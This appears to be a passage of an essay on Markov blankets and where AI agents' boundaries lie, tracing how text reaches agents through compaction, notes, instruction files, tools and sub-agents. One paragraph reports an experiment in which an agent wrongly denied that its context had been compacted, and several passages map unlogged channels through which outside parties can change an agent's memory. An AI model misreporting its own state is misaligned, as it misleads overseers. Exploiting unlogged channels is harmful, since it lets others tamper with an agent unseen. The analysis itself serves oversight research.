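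A cell's state two steps ahead also depends on its neighbours' next states, which depend on their own neighbours. These cells form a 5-by-5 block, with 24 boundary cells around the middle one. Lewandowski and colleagues explain that the boundary typically grows with the horizon because the current states of the inside and boundary determine the inside's next state but not the boundary's.

A boundary of (2k + 1)² − 1 cells is enough for a single cell for k steps. An agent would occupy many cells, so the table also gives numbers for a 10 by 10 patch.

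| Steps ahead | Boundary of one cell | Boundary of a 10 by 10 patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 96 |
| 10 | 440 | 800 |
| 100 | 40,400 | 44,000 |

One step ahead, the boundary is less than half the size of the patch, but ten steps ahead it is eight times as large as the patch.

### When an embedded program counts as a policy

Reinforcement learning usually treats the agent and the environment as separate things that exchange observations and actions. Lewandowski and colleagues prove the conditions under which this picture is accurate for an agent inside the world they model. They describe the agent as an automaton with an internal state θ, an input x and an output y. One function of x and θ produces the output, and another function of x and θ produces the next internal state.

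Their proposition concerns the case where, for some horizon k, the boundary of the internal state is exactly the input. Three things then follow:

- The automaton is equivalent to a k-horizon boundaried Markov process.
- Its environment is a partially observable Markov decision process, which is an environment with a state that responds to actions and that the agent sees only in part.
- Its behaviour is equivalent to a policy with memory, meaning a rule that chooses each action from the current input and an internal state.

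If the boundary over k steps is exactly the input, then x and θ determine the internal state k steps later. The world's k updates therefore amount to one update of the automaton. Everything else in the world can affect the automaton only by changing a later input.

In this proposition, k is the number of world steps that one update of the automaton takes. It can be more than one because the world has to carry out the automaton's computation. If the automaton is slower, more of its surroundings can affect it before it finishes an update, and the input has to include all of them. A program that reads its input once and then works for an hour meets the condition only if nothing else can change its internal state during that hour.

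### Long tasks

A boundary that is adequate for one step can be too small for several, even if nothing bypasses it. Suppose that E is a new coin toss at every step, P copies the previous E, and V copies the previous P. Infiltration is zero because P determines the next V. But two steps ahead, V will equal the present E, so the present E carries a full bit about that future V that the present V, A and P don't contain. The toss passes through the boundary, reaching P after one step and V after two.

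One way to deal with this is to widen the boundary until it contains everything that could arrive in time. The other is to keep the boundary narrow and record it at every step, as the path condition does. In the Game of Life, the states of a cell's 8 neighbours at the start and one step later determine the cell's state two steps ahead. This takes 16 recorded values, compared with 24 for the wider boundary. For 100 steps, it takes 800 values instead of 40,400.

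The narrow record is much smaller, but it is complete only at the end of the run. It can be used to explain why an agent did something, but predicting what the agent will do requires the wide boundary. A developer who inspects everything an agent will receive in its first step has therefore checked only that step.

This matters more for longer tasks, which developers seem likely to give agents as models improve. The research group METR evaluates public models on abilities relevant to AI research, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report fast progress that is becoming harder to measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. An agent may make many rounds of tool calls during a long task, and each round can bring in something that was far outside the boundary at the start.

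Software also lacks the limit that keeps the boundary manageable in the Game of Life, where influence spreads by at most one cell per step. If every program on a network exchanges data with ten others at each step, influence from up to a million programs can reach an agent within six steps.

These numbers are upper limits, because a boundary of this kind includes everything that could make a difference in any state of the world. The actual influence may be tiny, especially if the connections are noisy. If a coin's value passes through a chain of ten readings, each taken from the one before and correct 90% of the time, the last reading carries only about 0.008 bits of information about the coin. But computers copy text exactly, so a sentence can pass through ten files unchanged.

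### Someone has to choose the variables

Both formalisms assume that someone has already divided the world into parts. Critch requires a division that includes everything and counts nothing twice, but many divisions meet this requirement. One of them assigns the whole world to P and leaves the other parts empty, which makes infiltration and exfiltration zero. Zero infiltration and exfiltration therefore don't show that the boundary encloses anything interesting.

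Lewandowski and colleagues similarly start with given internal, input and output locations. In their world every location follows the same local rule, so any finite set of locations has a boundary, even an empty patch of grid. Having a boundary therefore does not distinguish agents from anything else. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) also takes the division between agent and environment for granted, starting with a "given interface" of observations and actions.

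Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. In an example they take from the computer scientist Nan Jiang, a learning algorithm processes its observations with a neural network. The boundary could enclose the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. Important quantities, such as which policy is optimal, can depend on this choice. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work, but the formulas above show that infiltration depends on where the boundary is drawn.

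Krakauer and colleagues worked out what happens to their own measure when part of the environment moves inside, and the same algebra applies to infiltration. Let D be the part that moves, such as a store of notes, and let R be the rest of the environment. Then

new infiltration = old infiltration − I(V′, A′; D | V, A, P) + I(D′; R | V′, A′, V, A, P, D).

The term after the minus sign is the information that D used to send inside without passing through P. The last term is the information that the rest of the environment now sends into D, beyond what V′ and A′ already reveal. Moving D inside reduces infiltration only if the first amount is larger than the second. If the agent read its notes only through P, the first amount is zero, so counting the notes as part of the agent cannot reduce infiltration.

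## Arguments over whether a Markov blanket picks out an agent

Even if someone chooses the variables and finds a set that perfectly separates inside from outside, it is an open question whether that set encloses an agent or just a convenient part of a model. Followers of Friston's theory have used Markov blankets to draw the boundaries of cells, minds, societies and even the Earth's climate system. This range has led other researchers to ask how much the mathematics contributes to these conclusions.

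### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that the literature uses one name for two different things. They use "Pearl blanket" for a set of variables in a model that lets a scientist ignore the model's other variables when she estimates a given one, and "Friston blanket" for what is meant to be a boundary in the world, such as the one between an organism and its surroundings. Because Pearl's mathematics is about models, inferring a boundary in the world from a blanket in a model requires extra assumptions about how the two are related.

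Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A tap from a doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can each activate the same spinal neurons, which make the leg kick. If we count the brain's command as internal, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is that child's other parent, so Pearl's rule puts the hammer in the patient's blanket. Counting the spinal neurons as internal too doesn't help, because the leg's movement then joins the blanket, and so does another person's kick if it moves the leg.

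The colleague's change to the program in the first section raised the same difficulty, but Bruineberg and colleagues turn it into a dilemma. If the blanket includes the hammer, the boundary does not match the patient. If we leave the hammer out, the remaining set is no longer a blanket, so we must be using something other than conditional independence to draw the boundary.

A finer graph could show that the hammer hits a tendon and not the neurons themselves, but it would only move the problem, because there is always a nearer cause, down to the chemicals at the last synapse. Modellers choose the level of detail to suit their data and purpose. For instance, brain scans that record only small blocks of tissue cannot support a model of individual neurons. The usual methods for choosing between models also favour the simplest one that explains the data, and a simple model may merge things that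 a boundary would have to separate.

A software agent's interactions with its environment are easier to list than a body's, because each file it opens and each message it sends is a distinct event. Someone still has to decide whether the variables are whole tool calls, individual tokens or network packets.

Someone also has to choose which variables count as internal. In an earlier draft of the paper, Bruineberg and colleagues point out that Pearl's rule finds the blanket of whichever variables one selects, but does not select them. Friston made such a choice in his 2013 paper, which simulates particles that gather into a clump. He defined the eight most densely connected particles as internal and then traced their blanket. He also counted only the electrochemical influences between particles, although the simulation included mechanical forces as well. A different cut-off or choice of forces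 could have given the same clump a different blanket.

Bruineberg and colleagues describe three ways to connect the model to the world. A literalist holds that the world really is a network of this kind. A realist holds that blankets represent real boundaries, as a map represents a coastline. An instrumentalist holds only that modelling the world this way is useful. Realism is the most natural position for a scientist, but a realist needs a reason to prefer one model over all the others that fit. It is unclear what the blanket adds once the realist has such a reason.

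Some realists also require the system to minimise free energy, a quantity that roughly measures how poorly the system's implicit model fits what it senses. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that far too many things meet this requirement. One can describe a Watt governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine's speed, as minimising free energy, and researchers have extended the approach to enzyme reactions and the climate.

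### Does an agent need a single boundary?

The journal printed 35 commentaries alongside the paper. One replies that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to yield a single boundary, and that relying on extra assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason to treat blankets as mere tools.

This reply seems right, though limited. A company has one boundary for tax, another for employment law and a third for computer security, and all of them are real. The extra assumptions specify what the boundary is for. But relying on them means accepting that conditional independence does not choose among the boundaries, which was a large part of the original complaint. The remaining dispute is over whether there are good assumptions to add.

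Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, object to the sharp division between the two kinds of blanket and propose a continuum from purely instrumental readings to fully realist ones. In their response to the commentaries, Bruineberg and colleagues are sympathetic to this idea, but less so to Ramstead's claim, in his commentary, that the two blankets are the same mathematical object in different settings. Besides independence, a Friston blanket requires a particular pattern of influences between the four groups of variables, which independence does not imply, as the second section explained.

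They also note that the theory's defenders agree on little. Some are firm realists, while others are instrumentalists about the whole framework. Friston writes that blankets carve nature at its joints, but concedes that there are many ways to do so.

### Nested and movable blankets

The philosopher Andy Clark welcomes the multiplicity. He and David Chalmers argued for the "extended mind" thesis, which holds that a person's mind can include objects outside the body. In their example, Otto, a man with impaired memory, relies on a notebook, and they argue that its entries can count among his beliefs even when he is not reading them.

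The philosopher Jakob Hohwy used Markov blankets to argue against this. In his view, the mind's blanket lies at the sense organs and at the motor signals in the spinal cord, so the notebook is outside it. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, replies that a living thing has nested blankets around its cells, its organs and its whole body, and can also have one around its body together with a tool. A spider's web lies outside the spider's body but belongs to the larger system that keeps the spider alive. A blind person's cane is part of the boundary through which its owner senses the world, but if the owner loses it, it becomes another object in the environment that they have to find.

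Blankets also change over time. A caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes have different bodies, senses and food, and no single boundary lasts the animal's whole life. Clark concludes that we should identify the agent with the process that keeps rebuilding its boundaries. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) mentions transient and porous boundaries as a standard criticism of Markov blankets, but Clark thinks we should expect such boundaries in creatures that learn and use tools.

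Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019) take a similar view in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, arguing that the mind's boundary is nested, exists at several scales and sometimes includes items in the environment. They go further than Clark by claiming that blankets supply precise criteria for where the mind ends, and that these criteria don't assume the answer in advance.

One of Hohwy's objections is that a notebook doesn't seem to play the right role in a system that constantly predicts its input and corrects its errors. Clark answers with a thought experiment about aliens whose brains store some memories as fixed images. To use such a memory, an alien has to retrieve the image and interpret it much as it would something it was seeing. He argues that we would still count the images as part of the alien's mind, so we cannot exclude the notebook just because it is inert and needs interpreting.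 An AI agent's persistent store works much like these images. Its text does nothing until the harness loads it, and the model then processes it like any other input.

Hohwy also objects that if one boundary includes the notebook and another excludes it, there seem to be two overlapping agents. Clark accepts both boundaries but denies that each defines a separate agent, because he thinks an agent is not tied to any fixed boundary.

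Clark argues that the choice of blanket depends on what we want to explain, and that no blanket is privileged in itself. When he discusses whether a facial expression is part of the thinking it assists, he therefore says that rephrasing the question in terms of blankets "goes no way at all towards providing an answer". In their earlier draft, Bruineberg and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion from similar claims about nested blankets. They argue that if we can place blankets anywhere, the boundaries no longer serve any interesting purpose.

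### What a blanket can settle about a file

That conclusion is too strong. Even if Clark is right, testing for a blanket can reveal something about a particular notebook or file, though not whether it is part of the agent.

Suppose an agent keeps a one-bit notes file. A narrow boundary leaves the file outside and records each read and write, and a wide one puts the file inside. If only the agent can change the file, both boundaries can pass the Markov blanket test, so the test gives no reason to prefer either.

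Now suppose that a colleague has a bit set by a fair coin toss and copies it into the file 10% of the time. As with the shared repository in the first section, the narrow boundary still holds but the wide one does not. Given what the agent wrote, the uncertainty about the file is 0.286 bits. Also knowing the colleague's bit reduces it to 0.235 bits, so the file and the colleague share about 0.05 bits of information that the wide boundary does not account for.

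The test shows whether anything can change the file without passing through the proposed boundary. It does not measure how much the agent relies on the file. For example, an agent may have exclusive control of a log that it never reads, while it consults a shared project plan at every step. The log can go inside the boundary without causing a leak, but the plan cannot unless the boundary records everyone else's edits. Clark's criterion, however, is how deeply a resource is integrated into the agent's routines, and by that standard the plan is a much stronger candidate than the log for being part of the agent.

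Someone worried about tampering needs to know about access, while someone explaining how the agent finished a long project needs to know about reliance. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein hope that blankets can settle where a mind ends, but this seems to require that access and reliance go together. They usually do for a brain, but shared files are a common exception.

### An agent that moves

Movable blankets also face a technical difficulty, because in Pearl's definition a blanket is a fixed set of variables. In 2023, AI safety researchers debated an argument that this makes Markov blankets unsuitable for locating agents at all. It has four steps:

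- Describe the world as a graph with fixed variables, such as one for the contents of each place at each moment.
- A blanket is a set of these variables, and the same set must work whatever values they turn out to have.
- If an agent stays still or follows a predictable path, we can enclose exactly the places it will occupy.
- If its path depends on what it senses, it will be in different places in different cases. Any fixed set then either misses the agent in some cases or includes places where the agent is not.

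For example, suppose an incoming message determines which of two servers an agent moves to, and each is equally likely. A boundary around only the first server would contain the agent half the time, while a boundary around both would always contain it but would also include whatever is running on the server it didn't move to.

Conditional independence is a property of the probabilities before anyone learns the actual values, so waiting to see where the agent goes doesn't help. Once every value is known, no variable can give new information about another, and any set of variables would therefore pass as a blanket.

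We could instead use a variable that tracks the agent, such as "the agent's current state". But then, according to the argument, we have already picked out the agent and no longer need a blanket to find it.

Another researcher replied that a blanket need not consist of the graph's original variables. Any quantity computable from the state of the world is a random variable and can be part of a blanket. For example, a person's skin temperature is well defined even as the person walks about, and one can define it without knowing where the person is. Similarly, "the text in whichever server is running this session" is a single variable, even though the server may change.

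The researcher who published the argument accepted this and withdrew the argument, acknowledging that it had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must fit neatly into a causal model. The reply also included a concession that the simplest version of the blanket proposal still lacks an account of where the agent is. For software this gap is fairly easy to fill, because a harness can give each session a persistent identifier. But an engineer then decides what the identifier covers, without an independence test to confirm the decision.

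The same researcher pointed out that the withdrawal created a problem. A calculated quantity has no position of its own in the causal graph, so it is no longer clear what its causes and effects are, or which parts of the blanket are inputs and which are outputs.

Suppose a variable stands for the text on whichever server is running the session, and we want to know what would happen if its value were different. We could edit the text on the current server or move the session to another server that already holds the new text. Both actions give the variable the same value, but only editing affects other programs that read the edited text. The question therefore has no single answer until we specify the action. This is a serious problem for anyone who, like Critch, wants a boundary with an inward and an outward direction.

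One possible repair is to build a simpler causal model on top of the detailed one, with a rule that matches every change in the simple model to one in the detailed model. Inputs and outputs then have a clear meaning again, but the modeller has to show that such a rule exists.

### Things with blankets that are not agents

A blanket with clear inputs and outputs may still enclose something nobody would call an agent, and the usual example is a rock. Heat and pressure reach a rock's interior only through its surface, so someone who knows the whole history of the surface learns little more about the interior by examining the surroundings.

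Simulated chemistry gives a similar result. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* concerns chemical spots that grow and divide somewhat like cells. The blanket that worked was a thick band around a spot. According to the paper, diffusion alone produces this blanket, and it does not distinguish an organism from any other region.

One could exclude rocks by requiring a system to maintain its own boundary, as an animal does when its wounds heal. However, this would also exclude many AI agents, as Critch's similar requirement does. One could also require a substantial exchange of information across the boundary. That would exclude rocks but include network routers, which exchange far more information than most agents do.

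Beck and Ramstead describe a more promising idea from the literature on Friston's theory, which is to classify objects by the statistics of their blankets. A blanket shows only that some object exists. The pattern of its inputs and outputs determines the object's type, so a rock and a coding agent would belong to different types.

But different systems can produce the same pattern. Suppose two programs try to repair a fault by running either command A, which works 90% of the time, or command B, which works 10% of the time. One is a script that always runs A. The other has tried both commands, learned that A works better and now always runs A too. As long as nothing changes, their blankets have identical statistics.

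### Tests that change the world

If we swap the effects of the commands and give both programs the results, the script keeps running A, which now succeeds only 10% of the time, while the other program soon switches to B.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of difference to define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock is not an agent by this definition, since it would roll downhill whatever the consequences. Observing a system's blanket under normal conditions is not enough to tell whether it is an agent, because the definition depends on what the system would do under changed conditions. One has to intervene, or know enough about how the system works to predict the result of an intervention.

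The test's result still depends on where one draws the boundary. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that switching it on cools the room. An ordinary thermostat keeps switching it on as the room gets colder, so the thermostat alone fails the test. But a designer who had known about the wiring would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its designer together pass it.

The same is true of a language model, whose weights do not change during use. If the effects of two commands had been swapped before training, the resulting model might have preferred the other command. If they are swapped during use, the model can respond only to what reaches its context window. A model that fails the test on its own may pass as part of a larger system that includes its harness or its training.

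Notes can also help an agent adapt. If an agent writes down that two commands have swapped effects, it can act on this in its next session without having to rediscover it. Running the test with and without a file therefore measures how much the agent relies on the file to adapt, which the independence test doesn't measure. This still doesn't establish that the file is part of the agent, because a manual written by someone else could help just as much.

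In *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing*, Btesh, Bramley and Lagnado (2022) make a related argument that the loose definition of Friston blankets hides the difference between observing and intervening. To learn from its own interventions, a system needs to represent its boundary so that it can tell which changes it caused. They suggest that this makes the blanket depend on the observer.

Yon and Corlett (2022), in *Causal surgery under a Markov blanket*, turn this into a hypothesis that psychologists can test. People and other animals may build a "cognitive blanket", a model of what they can and cannot control, and refine it by trying things out. If so, they should explore more when they are unsure what their actions do. Such a model can also be wrong. Some patients with psychosis believe they control events they cannot influence, or deny having performed their own actions. A system's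 clear idea of where it ends is therefore only weak evidence of where its boundary is.

A Markov blanket is defined in terms of probabilities, and Bruineberg and colleagues object that commentators who give it a causal meaning do not explain where that meaning comes from. The objection is fair when the evidence is purely observational, but it has less force for software, where an experimenter can restore a saved workspace, change one file and run the agent again.

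### Frames and redescriptions

The independence test and the intervention test both depend on a choice of boundary, so there may be no fact about what is an agent. Abel and colleagues conclude that agency exists only relative to a frame of reference. Philosophers have proposed that an agent must be distinct from its environment, be the source of its actions, have goals, and adapt. Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system has each of these four properties depends on prior choices, such as where its boundary lies and which goals count as meaningful.

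Agency can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary. A train's speed also depends on the frame, yet it has a correct value once we choose the ground as the frame. But physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and no comparable rules exist for agency. If one team counts an agent's notes as part of the agent and another doesn't, they may disagree about whether the agent adapts from one session to the next, and they can only resolve this by stating their boundaries.

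López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, try to avoid the regress by identifying the agent before the blanket. They start from living things, which produce and repair the parts that keep them going. A cell, for example, makes the enzymes and membranes it needs to make more enzymes and membranes. Once an observer has identified such an organisation, a Markov blanket can describe how its parts depend on one another. The blanket is then a "derived" description that does not explain why the boundary exists or lasts.

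On this account, a blanket is meaningful only if it matches how the system works. López-Díaz and Gershenson suggest asking three questions about any component with a candidate blanket. Do outside disturbances reach it through something that really measures them? Does it affect the rest of the system through something that really exerts control? And does its activity help maintain the processes that maintain it? They expect the answers to reveal many overlapping blankets within one organism, but acknowledge that there is still no general method for identifying the meaningful ones.

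The third question is the hardest for AI agents. A coding agent may measure and control a great deal, but the engineers and data centres that keep it running do not usually depend on the function it is rewriting. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that current AI systems, however skilled they become, have no stake in their own survival and do not produce the structures that interpret their signals. By their standard, even a perfect blanket around such a system would not enclose an agent in the biological sense. Engineers do not need so strict a definition, and it does not help them decide whether the notes file or the harness belongs inside the boundary of a system that people already call an agent.

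López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish three ways in which the description of a system may have to change over time. The probabilities may change while the graph stays the same, as when an agent comes to rely more on one source than another. The connections may change, as when the agent gains access to a file that was already in the model. Or the list of variables may change, because the system has acquired a new way to sense or act. Standard probabilistic models can represent the first two kinds of change, but López-Díaz and Gershenson say their mathematics for the third is not yet complete. An agent that writes itself a new tool in the middle of a task may be an example of the third kind, since the tool can open a channel that nobody included when they drew the boundary.

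## Tracing the connections in an AI agent: which boundaries hold and which break

Developers document most of the channels through which text reaches an AI agent, so we can propose a boundary, look for influences that bypass it, and move the boundary if we find any. The five boundaries in this table cover most of what people mean by an AI agent, and each encloses more than the one above it.

| Boundary | Internal states | Blanket | Influences that bypass the blanket |
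|---|---|---|---|
| Single computation | The model's activations | Context tokens and output tokens | None during the computation, though the weights carry information from training |
| Session | Also the working record | Messages, tool calls and tool results | Text that the harness adds during compaction |
| Session and store | Also notes and instruction files | The same | Edits by people and other sessions |
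| Tools included | Also the tool programs and their data | Messages, disk operations and network traffic | Updates to the tools |
| Whole system | Also sub-agents, scheduled runs and editable harness code | The same, for every component | Start signals, shared configuration files and the host computer |

The documentation establishes which connections exist. The conclusions about independence follow from the definitions and simple assumed probabilities, not from measurements of a running agent. Many of the examples come from Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic documents in detail.

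### A single computation

While a model computes, its activations depend on its weights and on the tokens in its context window. Let N be the activations, C the context tokens and E anything outside. If the weights are fixed, the tokens determine the activations, so someone who knows C has no uncertainty about N left for E to reduce:

I(N; E | C) ≤ H(N | C) = 0.

The context tokens are therefore a Markov blanket for the activations, whatever the outside world is like. The model draws each output token at random, but this randomness carries no information about E as long as the random number generator is independent of E. Each new token joins the context for the next one.

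Some providers save part of this computation. Waites (2026) explains in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself* that a provider can store the processed form of a conversation's opening and reload it when exactly the same opening appears again. The stored values come from the same tokens and weights, so reloading them doesn't let in anything new.

The blanket consists of the tokens the model receives, which may differ from those a user's program sends. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes rules that clear old tool results on the server before the prompt reaches the model. The user's log of a request can therefore contain text that the model did not receive in that request.

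A pocket calculator passes the same test. The keys pressed determine the state of its circuits, so they separate the circuits from the room. Any program that computes its result only from a recorded input also passes. Passing shows that a component has no other input, but it is no evidence that the component is an agent.

### Weights as a record of the past

The result above treats the weights as constant, so they share no information with anything. But the weights came from training on text about the world. If the world had been different, the text would probably have been different, and so would the weights. Once we treat the weights as a variable, the present tokens no longer separate them from the world.

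Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and training leaves the correct answer in the weights with probability 0.9. If the context doesn't mention the claim, the weights and the world share about 0.53 bits of information given the context. If the context contains a separate report that is also correct 90% of the time, they still share about 0.21 bits. If the context settles the question, they share zero bits.

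Nothing crosses the boundary during the computation, so infiltration is zero even though the snapshot condition fails. The weights already hold information about the environment from training, much as an agent's record still holds a file it read yesterday. A history that included the training data could account for this dependence, but a log that starts at the model's release cannot, because the inside and the outside already share information by then.

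*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) makes a similar point about robots and other physical agents. Sensory input continuously shapes their internal states, so these states accumulate statistical information about the environment. A language model's weights stop accumulating information when training ends, but they retain the information accumulated until then.

A researcher can treat the weights as constant when rerunning one model on several tasks, but not when following an agent through several versions. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that control robots, numbers the weights by development cycle because an agent's experience in one cycle can change its model for the next. The environment then affects the agent's internal states through training, so the training data belongs in the blanket.

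One can also put the weights themselves in the blanket. This restores independence exactly, but it leaves only the activations inside.

### A session and its compaction

Between calls to the model, a session consists mainly of its working record. In the simplest arrangement, which Waites describes, the client software drops nothing from this record. A complete log of the instructions, messages, tool calls and tool results is then enough to reconstruct the record, so these items form a Markov blanket for it.

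Context compaction complicates this, because another program rewrites the record. Waites built a version in which a second program monitors how many tokens the agent is using. When the number passes a threshold, the program goes through these steps:

- It pauses the agent and requests the contents of its memory.
- It has a language model summarise them.
- It replaces the agent's memory with the summary and lets the agent continue.

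No message, tool call or tool result carries the new text into the session.

Whether this breaks the boundary depends on what the summary is based on. Let R be the old record and R′ the new one. If R′ depends only on R and some private random draws, then I(R′; E | R) = 0, so infiltration is zero even though a program outside the agent's control wrote the agent's memory. The summary may omit or distort things, but it can't add information about E that R didn't already contain.

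According to Anthropic, after Claude Code compacts the record into a summary, it immediately rereads up to five of the files that the agent has read or edited in the session, choosing the most recently modified ones. Suppose a colleague has since set one bit in such a file by a fair coin toss. The new record then contains that bit and the old record gives no information about it, so I(R′; E | R) is one bit, even though the model never called a tool to get this information.

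The choice of which files to restore may be a second channel. If the agent has worked with six files, a colleague's edit to one of them may determine which five return. A file of more than 5,000 tokens comes back only as a reference to its location, so a change to its contents doesn't enter the agent's context until the agent opens the file. Claude Code also rereads the project's main instruction file from disk after compaction, as Anthropic explains in its guide to the agent's memory.

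The harness can restore the boundary by logging each automatic reread as a sensory state. The blanket then includes these rereads as well as messages, tool calls and tool results, so a researcher who has only the model's own tool calls will miss some of what entered the agent.

Developers can also influence the summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes how they can choose when compaction happens, write their own instructions for it, or run it in the background while the agent keeps working. Instructions that stay the same are part of the fixed rules, but a change made during a session is another outside influence that the blanket must include.

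OpenAI's system carries earlier state forward in an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Encryption doesn't affect conditional independence, because anyone with the key can recover the original from the encrypted text. A log that includes the item can therefore be a complete blanket even if the person who keeps the log can't read the item to check what the agent remembers.

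A summary can cause harm by leaving out information, even if nothing from outside gets into it. In Waites's example, a user tells a chatbot about a gambling problem and then talks about sports for four hours. If the summary keeps only the sports, the chatbot may later give betting tips. Neither infiltration nor exfiltration measures this loss of information inside the boundary.

Waites also tested what the agent would say about its own compaction. He set the threshold so low that a single message triggered compaction, which reduced 3,404 tokens to 541. When asked, the agent denied that any compaction had happened. It acknowledged that its context contained a summary, but said the system had provided it as a briefing at the start of the conversation. When Waites added a count of past compactions to the input, the same model answered correctly.

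The mistake is unsurprising, because the answer could depend only on the weights and the tokens, and the tokens contained no record of the change. So an agent's account of where its memory came from is weak evidence about its boundary unless the harness supplies the relevant facts.

### Adding the persistent store

A boundary around a single session leaves out what the agent needs to continue its work in later sessions, such as its notes and instruction files. If we count those files as internal, the system inside the boundary lasts from one session to the next.

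Anthropic documents several ways for others to change the agent's notes and instruction files. The notes are plain text, which the user can edit or delete at any time. Teams share a project's instruction files through version control, which distributes changes to a codebase. All working copies of a repository on the same machine also share one notes directory, so two sessions working in separate copies can write to the same notes.

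Each of these routes changes an internal state without a message or tool result, so it bypasses the blanket.

Claude Code guards one of these channels. When it first finds that a project's instructions import files from outside the working directory, it asks the user for approval, because other people may have committed those instructions. This helps keep out unwanted text, but it doesn't restore independence, because if a colleague edits the imported file after the user approves the import, the new text can still reach the agent.

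### Adding the tools

Many definitions of an agent include its tools. Dong and colleagues count the model, the harness and the body as the agent "wherever each of them runs". Their harness consists of tools, memory and the software that coordinates them. The model may run in a data centre and the harness on a workstation, so we can't use physical location to determine where such an agent ends.

Tools are also hard to separate from agents and environments. *AgentOrchestra*, by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), presents a protocol that lets developers convert agents, tools and environments into one another. Browser actions such as clicking can become a set of tools, a set of programming tools can become an environment, and a trading agent can become a market in which other agents train. Whether a program falls inside the agent's boundary may therefore depend on the configuration.

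If the session reaches its tools only through recorded calls and results, moving the tools inside the boundary can increase infiltration, as Critch defines it, but cannot reduce it. Suppose a search company adds one unpredictable bit to its index at every step. If the search tool is outside, the bit can reach the session only in a search result, which is part of the blanket. If the tool and its index are inside, every update changes an internal state directly, so infiltration is one bit per step even if the agent never searches.

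Recording the updates would bring infiltration back to zero. But the blanket would then contain all of the search company's updates, most of which are unrelated to the agent's work.

A wider boundary also needs more detailed logs. The text of a shell command is a sufficient active state as long as the shell is outside the boundary. Once the shell is inside, the active states are the changes the shell makes to the disk. Claude Code keeps snapshots that let users undo its edits, but Anthropic warns that these don't track files that shell commands change, so they would be an incomplete record of the wider boundary's active states.

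Some tools also keep sending text after the call that started them. Anthropic describes a monitoring tool that runs a script in the background and returns each line of the script's output. The agent makes one call and may receive hundreds of inputs over the next hour, each a separate sensory state.

### Adding sub-agents and scheduled runs

If a sub-agent is outside the boundary, its task description is an active state of the main agent and its final message is a sensory state. If the sub-agent is inside, much more of its activity matters, including the files it reads. In Anthropic's system, a sub-agent may explore dozens of files without any of their contents appearing in the main conversation, so a log of that conversation is not a blanket for the two agents together.

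De Vries describes how several agents can share one blanket. Some of each agent's sensory and active states connect it to the other agents, and the rest connect it to the world outside the group. If the coupling between agents meets certain conditions, the states that connect to the outside world form the group's blanket, and the others become internal to the group. For a coding agent with sub-agents, task descriptions and final messages would become internal, while the sub-agents' web requests would remain in the blanket.

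This is a sensible way to organise the logs, but the theory behind it assumes a stable long-run distribution. A sub-agent that runs for ten minutes doesn't have one, so the path condition suits it better.

In scheduled runs, the start of the run is also an input. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can repeat a task and choose its own delay of between one minute and one hour, and its cloud service can also start a run when another program sends a request or when someone proposes a change to a repository. If an outside event with a 50% chance decides whether a run starts at noon, the fact that it started carries one bit of information about the outside. A blanket that contains only messages and tool results omits this bit.

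The instructions for a repeated task may be stored in a file, and Anthropic notes that edits to the file take effect the next time the task runs. If the task next runs at noon, someone who edits the file at 11:59 can change what the agent does without sending it a message. The start signal and the version of the file therefore both belong in the blanket.

### When an agent edits its own code

A Claude Code user can ask the agent to write a text file that defines a new sub-agent with its own instructions and tools. Anthropic says that Claude Code normally detects a new or changed file within a few seconds and uses it for the next task without a restart. The agent can therefore change its own components, and so can a colleague if the team shares these files through version control.

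In *Dalek*, a design for an agent system that can maintain and copy itself, Xie (2026) argues that we cannot decide whether such an agent modifies itself until someone draws a boundary that determines whether the modified objects count as part of the agent. Writing the definition is an action on the environment if the boundary encloses only the session, but an internal change if it encloses the whole system. The write is the same in both cases, so measuring it cannot settle which description is correct.

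A test can still show whether anyone else can make the same change. If a colleague can replace the definition, the wider boundary has a gap, whatever we call the agent.

Xie deals with the ambiguity by declaring the boundary in advance. Every mechanism that can affect a claim about the system must either belong to the machine or appear in a list of assumptions about its host. Dalek's list contains three services: running programs, storing data and using a network. The machine has no clock, so an outside tick must arrive as a recorded message like any other input. This would solve the problem of unrecorded start signals.

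Dalek also keeps the current rules fixed while the machine builds a successor, and applies the revised rules only to the successor. Similarly, one can hold the list of variables fixed until the agent installs a new component, then draw a new boundary for the period that follows. Each period then has a definite blanket, although someone still has to decide which earlier system the new one continues.

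Dalek's boundary is stricter than that of most agents, but it isn't a Markov blanket. Its log covers messages and changes to the machine's components. But a running component can read a file or use the network directly, and the log omits this unless the component reports it. Xie acknowledges this limit and makes no claims about such effects.

One of Xie's tests shows another gap in the boundary, because someone outside can change the machine's internal state without sending it a message. He stopped the machine, deleted one component's log from the host's disk and restarted the machine. It detected that the component was missing and rebuilt it from a stored description, as intended, but the new log was empty, so the component's history was lost. An administrator with access to an ordinary agent's disk could change the agent in the same way.

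### One shared file in three places

We can see the drawbacks of each choice of boundary in an example where an agent and a colleague can both change a single file that stores one bit.

Suppose first that the file is inside, because the agent uses it as memory. The colleague tosses a fair coin, E, and overwrites the file with the result. Nothing in the inside or the blanket predicts the toss, so

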